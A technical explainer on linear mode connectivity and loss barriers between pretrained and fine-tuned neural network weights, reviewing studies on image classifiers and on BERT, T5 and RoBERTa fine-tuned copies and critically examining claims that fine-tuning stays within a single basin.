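# Linear mode connectivity between pretrained and fine-tuned language model weights

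## What a straight path between two sets of weights measures

Two neural networks with the same architecture but different weights have linear mode connectivity if every weighted average of their weights produces a network that performs about as well as they do. Researchers use this property to judge whether separate training runs ended in the same region of weight space and, for language models, whether fine-tuning moved a model out of the region where it started.

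A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes these probabilities through a long series of layers that multiply and add, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Current models have billions of them. Listed in a fixed order, the weights form a vector, usually written θ. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) treats a network this way. A model with seven billion weights is then a point in a space of seven billion dimensions.

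The loss L(θ) measures how badly the model with weights θ predicts a given dataset. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the dataset and measured in nats. A loss of 2.40 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct token. Every point in weight space has a loss, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape at that point. Training moves the weights downhill in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

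Pretraining produces the base model by training from random weights on a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning trains a copy of the base model further on a narrower dataset or towards a different objective. Post-training is the series of fine-tuning stages (supervised examples, preference training, reinforcement learning) that developers use to turn a base model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the architecture, so the base and fine-tuned models are two points in the same weight space, and a straight line runs between them.

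### The loss barrier

Linear interpolation computes points on the straight line between two weight vectors, θ₀ and θ₁. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture is (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. At α = 0.3, each weight is 70% of its value in the first model plus 30% of its value in the second. The result is one new network that nobody trained, which is different from running both models and averaging their answers.

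There is no general reason for such a mixture to work. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, point out that networks are non-linear and built in layers, so averaging the weights of two good networks need not give a good one, and a rise in loss between them is what one should expect. The loss barrier measures the size of that rise:

B = max over α of [L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₀) − αL(θ₁)]

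The first term is the loss of the mixture. The other two terms subtract the average of the endpoint losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. This average is the height at α of the chord, the straight line joining the endpoint losses. B is therefore the greatest height of the loss curve above its chord. It cannot be negative because the difference is zero at α = 0 and α = 1.

Suppose the endpoint losses are 2.40 and 2.50 nats, so the chord is at 2.45 at the midpoint. If the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 2.44, it is slightly below the chord, and there is no barrier as long as no other mixture is above the chord. If the mixture instead has a loss of 4.90 and this is the worst point on the path, the barrier is 4.90 − 2.45 = 2.45 nats. A barrier this large means that the typical probability of the correct token has dropped from about 9% to under 1%, even though every weight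 in the network lies between the corresponding weights of two working models.

Loss can also rise steadily along a path without a barrier. If the endpoints have losses of 2.40 and 3.40, and the mixtures a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along have losses of 2.55, 2.80 and 3.10, the curve stays below the chord, which is at 2.65, 2.90 and 3.15 at those points, so B is zero. The second model is worse on this dataset, and the mixtures get worse in proportion to its share of the weights. If the losses were instead 3.30 at the midpoint and 3.35 at three quarters, the path would still rise all the way, but it would have a barrier of 0.40, the midpoint's height above the chord.

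Published figures do not all follow this convention. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) both subtract the plain mean of the two endpoint losses at every α, though *Git Re-Basin* restricts the definition to endpoints of nearly equal loss. Without that restriction, any two models whose losses differ by one nat get a barrier of at least half a nat, even if the loss changes linearly along the path. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) counts even a monotonic increase in loss as a barrier.

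The choice of baseline matters for language models because a base model and its fine-tuned version often have quite different losses on the same text. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, interpolated between Meta's Llama-3.2-1B base model and its instruct version and found that the loss on Wikipedia text rises from 3.22 nats at the instruct end to 5.91 at the base end. Wang subtracts the instruct model's loss at every α, so almost all of the reported peak of 2.68 nats is the gap between the endpoints. Under the formula above, the barrier could be zero or larger, depending on the shape of the loss curve between the endpoints.

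Frankle and colleagues measure the share of misclassified images instead of the loss, and treat any B under two percentage points as no barrier, to allow for noise. Nobody can test every α, so a measured barrier is a lower bound on the true one. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, evaluate 51 evenly spaced points. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) uses 21 and warns that this could miss a spike narrower than the spacing.

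### Which data, and which two models

L(θ) and B are defined only for a given dataset, and there are three natural choices when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy. The first is text like the pretraining corpus, where the base model usually has the lower loss and the path shows whether the models between the endpoints still predict general text well. The second is the fine-tuning task, where the fine-tuned model usually has the lower loss. The third is a corpus that neither model was specially trained on. This makes the comparison more even, but the corpus may have little to do with what fine-tuning changed. For example, a flat path on Wikipedia articles doesn't show how the same interpolated models would perform on arithmetic.

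Whether accuracy rises or falls along a straight path can depend on the data used to measure it, as Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) show in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned two copies of T5, an early language model from Google, each on a different collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Along the line from the first model to the second, accuracy on the first collection fell almost steadily while accuracy on the second rose. Accuracy did not fall well below both endpoints on either collection.

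The barrier can differ between training and test examples even when both come from the same source. Lin and Wang studied small networks that fit their training examples long before they generalise to new ones. In one setting, the barrier on test examples stayed close to zero for most of the run, while training examples showed a clear barrier that disappeared only late in the run.

The measurement also depends on the endpoints. A straight path from the base model to a fine-tuned model shows whether loss rises between the weights before and after fine-tuning. A straight path between two fine-tuned models shows whether two runs from the same starting point ended in the same low-loss region. Two fine-tuned models can each have a low-loss path to the base model without having one to each other. For example, if the low-loss region is L-shaped, with the base model at the corner and a fine-tuned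 model at the end of each arm, both straight paths from the base model stay inside the region, but the straight path between the fine-tuned models leaves it.

A missing loss barrier between a base model and its fine-tuned version is also weaker evidence of closeness when the base model cannot yet do the task than when both models do it well. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, report that the loss typically falls all the way along the line from a network's initial random weights to its trained ones. Vlaar and Frankle trained a small network on handwritten digits and found the same steady fall along lines to the trained weights from random starting points the network had never visited. The loss can therefore fall steadily between two networks with no shared history. A base model is far from random, but on a task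 it cannot yet do, its path to the fine-tuned model resembles these descents.

### Two copies of one half-trained network

Frankle and colleagues introduced the test to find out how much the randomness in training affects its outcome. SGD presents examples in random order, and image classifiers also train on randomly cropped or flipped versions of each picture.

They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two finished networks' weights. Repeating this for many values of k, with nine combinations of starting weights and random orders for each, showed when in training the outcome became fixed.

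With k = 0, the copies shared only their random initial weights. Only the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, produced linearly connected copies. For all the others, error along the path rose to the level of random guessing, although both endpoints were good classifiers. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, produced connected copies if they split after 3% of training. The larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, needed 20%. Copies that split after these points finished in one linearly connected region, whatever order the data came in.

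Frankle and colleagues found, in two of the networks, that the barriers between copies depended on the state of the network at the split and not on the length of the remaining training. Copies that split late normally have less time to drift apart, so the researchers gave every pair a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate (the size of the training steps) reset to its initial schedule. The barriers were the same as before.

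They insisted on straight paths because earlier work had found winding low-loss paths between networks trained from different random weights. If a curve can join almost any two good networks, we learn nothing about a particular pair by finding one. Neyshabur and colleagues, who formally define "basin" in terms of convex regions, chose straight paths for the same reason.

Fine-tuning a language model twice from one base model repeats the experiment with the split at the end of pretraining, so we would expect the two copies to be connected. The result may not carry over, though, because both copies in the original experiment kept the data and objective used before the split, whereas fine-tuning changes the data, the objective, or both.

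### Neurons in a different order

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons, where the first multiplies x by 1 and the second by −1. Each neuron passes on a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. The output is the sum of the two, which is the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output, but it changes the list of input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The average of the two lists is (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

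Permutation symmetry is the general form of this. Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing its function. Applying a permutation matrix P replaces the layer's weights W with PW, its offsets b with Pb, and the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate that ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ such orderings.

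Language models have the same freedom in their feed-forward neurons and in their attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text. Llama and Qwen models have additional freedom. Each of their layers reads from and adds to a shared vector, and Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that one can reorder the vector's entries and flip their signs, with matching changes to the weights, without altering the model's function. Sweeney relabelled a copy of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, in this way, without further training, and interpolated between the original and the copy. The barrier was 6.36 nats even though the two models compute the same function, and undoing the relabelling reduced it to 0.00.

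Networks trained from different random weights generally don't have corresponding neurons in the same positions, so one has to align the neurons before a straight path between the networks is informative. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most networks found by SGD are linearly connected after suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues built algorithms to find this reordering and reduced the barrier between two independently trained ResNets to zero on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A barrier remained on ImageNet. They also constructed, without using SGD, a pair of networks that no reordering linearly connects.

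Models with a common starting point usually need none of this. Fine-tuning moves each neuron's weights only slightly, and to swap two neurons it would have to move each one's weights all the way to the other's. Wang's measurements on one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that fine-tuning came nowhere near doing so there. The cosine similarity between the feed-forward weights of the base and instruct versions (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is about 1.000. After a random shuffle of the block's 8,960 neurons, which preserves its function, the similarity is 0.002.

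Sweeney took an equal average of the weights of two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic and the other on Yelp reviews. With no alignment, the averaged model sorted 91% of the news stories correctly. When Sweeney deliberately relabelled one copy before averaging, accuracy fell to 27%, and recovering the hidden relabelling restored it to 91%.

Networks that start from the same weights can still end up with a barrier between them, as Frankle and colleagues found when they split training runs early. Differences in neuron ordering don't seem to cause these barriers. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that were identical except for a tiny disturbance to the weights of one, and found large barriers when the disturbance came early. Searching for a better ordering of the neurons did not lower them. A more thorough search might have, but the same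 kind of search does lower barriers between networks with different random starts, so Kwok and colleagues think it more likely that the pairs had learned different functions. A barrier between models derived from the same base is therefore worth taking seriously as a sign that they learned different functions.

### From shared basin to shared computation

Neyshabur and colleagues studied image classifiers and concluded that a network trained from pretrained weights "stays in the same basin in the loss landscape". A basin is a region where the loss stays low and straight paths between models meet no barrier. Staying in the basin does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning only adjusts the strength of what pretraining built, or that the model's mechanism, the way it gets from input to output, stays the same.

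Measurements of B bear on the first half of that thought. They cannot establish the second, because only losses enter the formula, and two models can have equal losses while relying on different features of the input. The link from basin to mechanism needs evidence of its own, for instance from image classifiers trained with a planted cue. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuned models stay in the basin of the base model they started from.
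2. Models in one basin compute in the same way.
3. Therefore fine-tuning cannot restructure a model's computation.

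## Image classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights

The claim that a fine-tuned model stays in its base model's basin comes from a 2020 study of image classifiers by Neyshabur and colleagues. They examined what a network gains by starting from pretrained weights, and excluded language models because transfer between tasks works differently for text. Later experiments on BERT, T5 and other language models found fine-tuned copies of the same base model in separate basins.

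### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used four datasets, with 50,000 training images from each. Three were parts of DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles: photographs ("real"), clip art ("clipart"), and doodles by players of an online game ("quickdraw"). The fourth, CheXpert, consists of chest X-rays, in which the network had to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, meaning from random weights, on the same images.

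Pretraining raised accuracy on clipart from 58% to 74%. Part of the benefit came from the pretrained weights being a good starting point for training, independent of any help in recognising shapes. When the target images were cut into blocks and shuffled, even down to single pixels, the pretrained networks still learned quickly, while the networks trained from scratch slowed down sharply.

The researchers then interpolated between the final weights of pairs of networks and tested the interpolated networks on images from the four target datasets. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks on any dataset, and some interpolated networks did slightly better than both endpoints. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them. Starting both from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, which fits what Frankle and colleagues found when they split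 runs at the very start of training.

All the DomainNet sets have the same 345 categories, so the researchers could also mix networks fine-tuned on different styles. For example, they mixed a network fine-tuned on doodles with one fine-tuned on photographs and tested the mixtures on clip art, which neither had seen in fine-tuning. Mixtures in the middle of the path between the two networks were more accurate than either network alone. The researchers took this as evidence that the fine-tuned networks for all these domains lie in the same basin.

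Two fine-tuned networks also ended closer together than two networks trained from scratch. The distance between their weights was 178 against 822 on clipart, and 200 against 255 on CheXpert. Although the difference on CheXpert was much smaller, only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them there, so distance alone doesn't explain the barriers.

Neyshabur and colleagues also claim that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but their counts for clipart support this only weakly. Two fine-tuned networks shared 3,165 mistakes, and there were 1,203 that only one of them made. For two networks trained from scratch, the counts were 5,359 and 1,631. The fine-tuned pair disagreed less often, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. The fine-tuned networks shared 72% of their mistakes, while the networks trained from scratch shared 77%.

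Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, repeated the barrier test with ResNet-50 on three other image datasets. They also found no significant barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and they called the region these networks share the "pre-train basin". Further rounds of training at high learning rates moved networks out of the basin, but their average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, was 82.5%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

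### The (ε, δ)-basin

Neyshabur and colleagues give a formal definition of a basin. It starts from a closed convex set S of weight vectors, where "convex" means that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S. Let μ be the average loss over S. The set is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets three conditions:

1. The loss is nearly constant inside S. For a point chosen at random from S, the loss differs from μ by at most ε on average.
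2. The loss rises around the edge. Choose two random points in S and follow the line from one through the other to the edge of S. From there, take a step of typical length δ in a random direction, changing all the weights a little. The average loss after such steps is at least μ + 2ε.
3. The loss also rises straight ahead. From the same point on the edge, continue along the same line by a random distance of typical size δ. Again, the average loss is at least μ + 2ε.

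ε describes how flat the region is, and δ describes how far past its edge the loss rises. Without the requirements at the edge, any small patch of a large flat region would count as a separate basin. The flatness requirement applies to an average, so S can contain a few points with high loss.

To estimate ε and δ, the researchers used the error rate as the loss and extended the line between two fine-tuned networks in both directions until performance fell. For the real photographs, ε was 0.0038, δ was 49.14 and μ was 0.211. Error rates inside the basin therefore typically stay within about 0.4 percentage points of 21.1%, and the error rises noticeably within a step about a quarter as long as the distance between the two networks. Pairs trained from scratch did not fit in one basin for any reasonable ε.

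These estimates cover one line segment in a space of about 25 million dimensions. They show that two fine-tuned networks lie in a common flat region, but that segment did not include the base model.

### The base model was never an endpoint

None of the barrier tests in the paper or its appendix uses the pretrained model as an endpoint. Besides the pairs already described, the tests cover the best and final checkpoints of a single run, and networks fine-tuned on combinations of DomainNet sets. The researchers evaluated the interpolated models on DomainNet or CheXpert images, never on ImageNet. Still, they cite these tests as evidence that the pretrained and fine-tuned models share a basin.

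A direct test would have required giving the base model and the fine-tuned network the same output layer before interpolating between their weights. The base model has one output for each ImageNet category, while the fine-tuned networks have 345 or five, so the complete models are not in the same weight space. The choice of output layer affects which data the interpolated networks can be tested on.

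Two fine-tuned networks can share a basin that doesn't contain their base model if both runs first leave the base model's region in the same direction and separate only afterwards. The distances on CheXpert are consistent with this. Each fine-tuned network was about 237 from the base model. Two runs that moved that far in unrelated directions would end about 237 × √2 ≈ 336 apart, because unrelated directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. The actual distance was 200, so the runs shared much of their movement. This calculation is only suggestive, because the appendix gives far larger distances from the starting weights and doesn't explain the difference in scale.

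The study does have some indirect evidence about the base model. In one experiment, the researchers moved a single layer or block from its pretrained weights to its fine-tuned weights while the rest of the network stayed fine-tuned. Later layers were more sensitive to this than early ones. However, such a path starts from a mostly fine-tuned network, so it doesn't show how performance changes between the two complete models.

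They also fine-tuned from earlier pretraining checkpoints and found that the last part of pretraining added little to final accuracy. They suggest this is because the network enters its final basin before pretraining ends. Kwok and colleagues found a related pattern when they pretrained ResNet-50 on one CIFAR dataset and fine-tuned slightly perturbed copies on another. With long enough pretraining, the barriers between the copies nearly disappeared. Here too, both endpoints were fine-tuned networks.

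Vlaar and Frankle fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR images and found that the loss on CIFAR test images fell steadily along the line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. Since the pretrained model could not yet do the task, this is weak evidence of a shared basin. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) provides a better test, because its pretrained models could already classify the target images before fine-tuning. Every mixture's accuracy on ImageNet was higher than a linear interpolation of the two endpoint accuracies. Because ImageNet was the fine-tuning target, the result doesn't show whether mixtures keep their performance on the pretraining data. The paper also notes that Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between two fine-tuned models, not between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

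*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2020 study as evidence that fine-tuned models are linearly connected to the original pretrained model on the pretraining data. This may well hold for many vision models, but the 2020 study didn't measure it. The experiments in the 2022 paper apply the interpolation test to classifiers with a planted cue.

In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on several image collections and measured how far the weights moved. Adjusted for the number of images, the distance was about three times as large for a collection of car models as for one of common objects. They concluded that fine-tuning on data like the pretraining data keeps a network in the flat region around its pretrained weights, while very different data may move it out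 of that region, but they did not test this by interpolation.

### Similar weights and dissimilar features

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA as a measure for comparing layers of neural networks.

To compute it, one runs the same n images through both networks and records the activity of every neuron in the chosen layers. This gives a matrix X for one network and Y for the other, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

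CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a simpler way to read the formula. The matrix XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of how similarly the first network responds to each pair of images, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the tables, so networks need no alignment before the comparison. Kornblith and colleagues checked the measure on ten small networks with different random starting weights. Choosing the most similar layer by CKA identified the corresponding layer in another network 99.3% of the time.

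On CheXpert, Neyshabur and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Two from scratch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

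The paper's description of the base and fine-tuned models' features as highly similar is fair for the early layers, in comparison with networks trained from scratch, but not for the last block. In that block, the fine-tuned network is about as dissimilar to its own base model as two networks trained from scratch are to each other. The two fine-tuned networks have no barrier between them, yet their similarity score in that block is only 0.16, so sharing a basin does not guarantee similar features at every depth.

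When the target was clipart, similarity to the base model fell from 0.33 in the first layer to 0.15 in the third block, then rose to 0.50 in the last, so the decline is not universal. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning on medical datasets. The features stayed broadly similar except in the final layers, and larger datasets changed them from an earlier layer onwards. This supports a large change late in the network, but suggests that the middle layers change less than the CheXpert scores imply.

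The absolute values in the table also need caution. The scores for networks trained from scratch are close to zero, but Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights develop similar features. A known bias in CKA doesn't explain the difference, because it raises scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that scores drift towards 1 when there are many neurons and few examples. Comparing scores within the table is safer than interpreting 0.05 on its own.

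A low CKA score, even if measured correctly, doesn't prove that the mechanism changed. Suppose a layer in one network carries a single signal, a, and the next layer uses it to produce the answer. In a second network, the same layer carries a and an unrelated signal, b, with ten times the amplitude, which the next layer ignores. Both networks produce the same answer in the same way, but their CKA is about 0.01 because b dominates the similarities between inputs in the second network. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives this effect for irrelevant noise in general.

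CKA can also be high when two networks base their answers on different signals. If both networks carry the strong, unused signal b, but one uses a and the other uses an unrelated signal c, their CKA is above 0.999. The fall to 0.05 on CheXpert is therefore evidence that fine-tuning rearranged the strongest features of the last block. Testing whether it also changed how the network makes diagnoses would require an intervention, such as changing one attribute of the X-rays or disabling part of the network and checking whether the diagnoses change.

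## BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and OLMo: when one starting point leads to several basins

Fine-tuned copies of one language model do not always share a basin. The clearest example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) interpolated between copies of BERT that had started from the same weights and learned the same task from the same examples. They found clear barriers between some of these copies. Experiments on T5, RoBERTa and OLMo have given conflicting results, partly because researchers measured connectivity in different ways.

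### Clusters among copies of BERT

Juneja and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, 100 on QQP and 48 on CoLA. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QQP, it decides whether two Quora questions have the same meaning. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Copies for the same task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples. For MNLI and QQP, the seed also set the starting weights of the classification head, a small output layer added to BERT to predict the label.

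The copies for each task scored about equally well on ordinary test examples, so the researchers also used diagnostic examples that expose shortcuts. For MNLI, these came from a set called HANS. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies any second sentence whose words all occur in it. A model that ignores word order in this way would conclude from "The doctor thanked the nurse" that the nurse thanked the doctor. Another shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies any second sentence that is a complete grammatical unit within it. This fails on "If the doctor left, the nurse slept", which doesn't imply that the doctor left.

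Juneja and colleagues picked the five copies that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut and the five that resisted it least. They then measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the lines between their weights. Copies from the same group were well connected, but the loss rose and the accuracy fell between copies from different groups. They plot these barriers but don't give their heights as numbers.

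They sorted all the copies into groups using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Suppose both endpoints have a loss of 0.50, and the loss falls to 0.40 a quarter of the way along, climbs to 0.48 at the midpoint and falls to 0.40 again at three quarters. The loss never rises above the chord, so the ordinary barrier B is zero. But the barrier between the two low points is 0.08, so the convexity gap is 0.08 and captures a ridge that B misses.

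A clustering algorithm then divided the copies for each task into two groups according to these gaps. The groups had the following average scores:

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary examples, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | Reordered questions, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
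| CoLA | Ordinary examples, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other publications, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 combines the share of true duplicates a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. The correlation for CoLA is 1 for perfect judgements and 0 for guessing.

The smaller MNLI cluster contains 12 of the 100 copies, which behave much like bag-of-words models. Copies in the larger cluster rely on word overlap less often but tend to use the syntactic shortcut. The 12 copies do better on examples that test for the syntactic shortcut, probably because they haven't learned enough syntax to use it.

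Juneja and colleagues' name for the better copies, "generalizing" models, is generous, because the larger cluster averages only 30% on the HANS examples in the table. The right answer to every one of these examples is that the second sentence does not follow, and random guessing would score 50%. Scores within the cluster also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so copies in one basin can differ considerably in how far they rely on a shortcut.

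The other two tasks give weaker evidence that barriers separate strategies. On QQP, the clusters differ only slightly on the diagnostic examples, and scores on ordinary examples separate them more clearly. The researchers accept that word order may not be the real difference between those clusters. On CoLA, the smaller cluster has only one copy, which did better than all the others on sentences from other publications.

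### What pushed the copies apart

Differences in neuron order don't seem to explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment method of Ainsworth and colleagues within BERT's attention heads and found that the neurons already matched. This check doesn't cover every symmetry. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues study symmetries beyond neuron reordering that make independently trained models appear to lie in separate basins. Such symmetries are less likely to matter for copies of one base model, which start in the same arrangement.

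More training of the same kind would probably not have merged the clusters, because a run seems to stay in a basin once it is well inside. As fine-tuning on QQP continued, some copies near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but copies near the middle of either cluster moved still closer to its centre.

The untrained classification head seems to be part of the cause. In an experiment on MNLI, Juneja and colleagues first trained the head alone, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. The convexity gaps became much smaller, and the division into clusters mostly disappeared. With BERT frozen, training the head is a convex problem, so different runs arrive at similar heads before the rest of the network starts to change. But a random head cannot be the only cause, because the CoLA copies all began with the same head and one of them still ended up behind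 a barrier.

The distance between two copies' weights may also matter more than the barriers between them. It strongly predicted their behaviour on HANS too, and the researchers think basins might affect strategy by forcing copies further apart. But barriers grew with distance at a different rate within clusters than between them, which suggests that distance is not the only factor.

### Connected copies of T5

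Qin and colleagues found far better connectivity when they fine-tuned T5. They trained pairs of copies on MNLI and on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension dataset, and changed one aspect of training at a time. For each pair, they tested 24 mixtures and both endpoints.

Fully fine-tuned copies showed no noticeable drop in accuracy between them when they were trained on examples in different orders or had different random noise added to their starting weights. They also stayed connected when they used different learning rates or batch sizes, or were trained on different halves of MNLI, so connectivity doesn't require the copies to have memorised the same examples. The best mixture of two copies trained for 50,000 steps with different data orders scored 87.9% on MNLI, compared with 87.5% for the better of the two copies.

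Straight-line connectivity was worse for adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model. Training them changes about 2.4% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by a large amount along the straight line between adapters with different random starting weights, although they could still be joined by a curve along which accuracy stayed high. Connectivity was worse even though the pretrained weights stayed unchanged, because the adapters were the only parts trained and had no common starting point.

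Qin and colleagues ran each test three times and report averages. Three pairs are too few to rule out clusters like those in BERT. If 12 of 100 copies are in one cluster and 88 in the other, about 21% of pairs have one copy in each. The chance that three separate pairs include none of these is 0.79³, or about 49%. With one outlier among 48 copies, as on CoLA, the chance is about 88%. T5 may well have fewer separate basins than BERT, but three tests could easily miss a rare one.

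*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests only two pairs of models but gives margins of error. The models in each pair were fine-tuned from the same released network with different seeds. One pair has an accuracy barrier of 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5, and the other has no clear barrier. Both results are below the two points that Frankle and colleagues allowed for noise. The models in the first pair still disagree on 8.3% of their decisions. Averaging their weights equally gives a model that disagrees with one of them on 4.2% of decisions and with the other on 4.7%, so its behaviour is roughly midway between theirs.

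Qin and colleagues also compared two copies of RoBERTa fine-tuned on different tasks. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but a longer, slightly different pretraining. They trained one copy on MNLI and the other to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Each performed near chance on the other's task, so the paper calls them disconnected. This does not imply a loss barrier, because the loss can rise all the way to the weaker endpoint without exceeding the straight line between the two endpoint losses.

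### A bounded region of fine-tuned RoBERTa models

In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) compared such models by removing each model's classification head, freezing the remaining weights and training a new head on a dataset before measuring the loss on it. The loss then depends on how useful the model's features are for the task, regardless of which labels the old head produced.

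When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on 36 datasets, the resulting weights clearly reflected the training data. Subtracting the base weights from each fine-tuned model gave a weight delta, and the deltas were then grouped by direction. With 20 runs for each of 12 general language datasets, the groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. Models trained on different datasets for the same kind of task also tended to have deltas that pointed in similar directions.

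The researchers then interpolated linearly between the models in 10 pairs both fine-tuned on MNLI, 25 pairs that combined MNLI with another inference dataset, and 25 pairs that combined MNLI with sentiment classification. On average, the interpolated models performed as well as the endpoints or better. The researchers also sampled from the convex hull of each group, the set of all weighted averages of its members. Models sampled from the hull of the five MNLI models had a lower MNLI loss than the original five in 88% of comparisons.

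Linear extrapolation uses the same formula as interpolation but lets α go below 0 or above 1, which extends the line beyond both models. The loss stayed flat between two fine-tuned models but rose steeply beyond them, and performance soon collapsed. Gueta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to leave models near the edge of a bounded low-loss region, with better models closer to its centre.

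They also started from the average of the MNLI copies and moved away from it in random directions. Accuracy stayed good until they were about as far from the average as the fine-tuned copies are, then fell. When they moved towards the point where every weight is zero, however, performance stayed good well beyond that distance, and they have no explanation for this.

Gueta and colleagues note that they found one region per dataset, whereas Juneja and colleagues found several basins. These results conflict less directly than they seem to, because the two groups used different base models, and Gueta and colleagues averaged their results over a few pairs of copies, which can hide an occasional barrier. More importantly, they trained a new head for every mixture. If two copies encode the answer differently, their averaged head may read the averaged features badly. An ordinary barrier test would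 then record a high loss, even though a newly trained head might still recover the answer. Low loss with a new head therefore shows that useful information survives averaging, but not that the complete averaged model works.

The region that fine-tuning reaches also depends on the base model. When Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned two separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa on the same datasets, the fine-tuned models grouped by base model rather than by dataset. Models with the same ability can therefore lie in many parts of weight space, and fine-tuning normally reaches one near its starting point.

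### Whether longer pretraining leads to one basin

The contrast between BERT and the other models suggests the hypothesis that more thorough pretraining makes a base model's fine-tuned copies land in one basin more reliably. A lightly trained model might contain several rough sets of features that each solve the new task, so random details of fine-tuning would determine which set it uses. In a heavily trained model, one set would stand out, and every run would use it. Fine-tuning would then be less path-dependent, with its outcome depending less on details such as data order. If BERT's copies diverge because BERT is far from convergence, copies of large models that see most of their pretraining text only once might diverge too.

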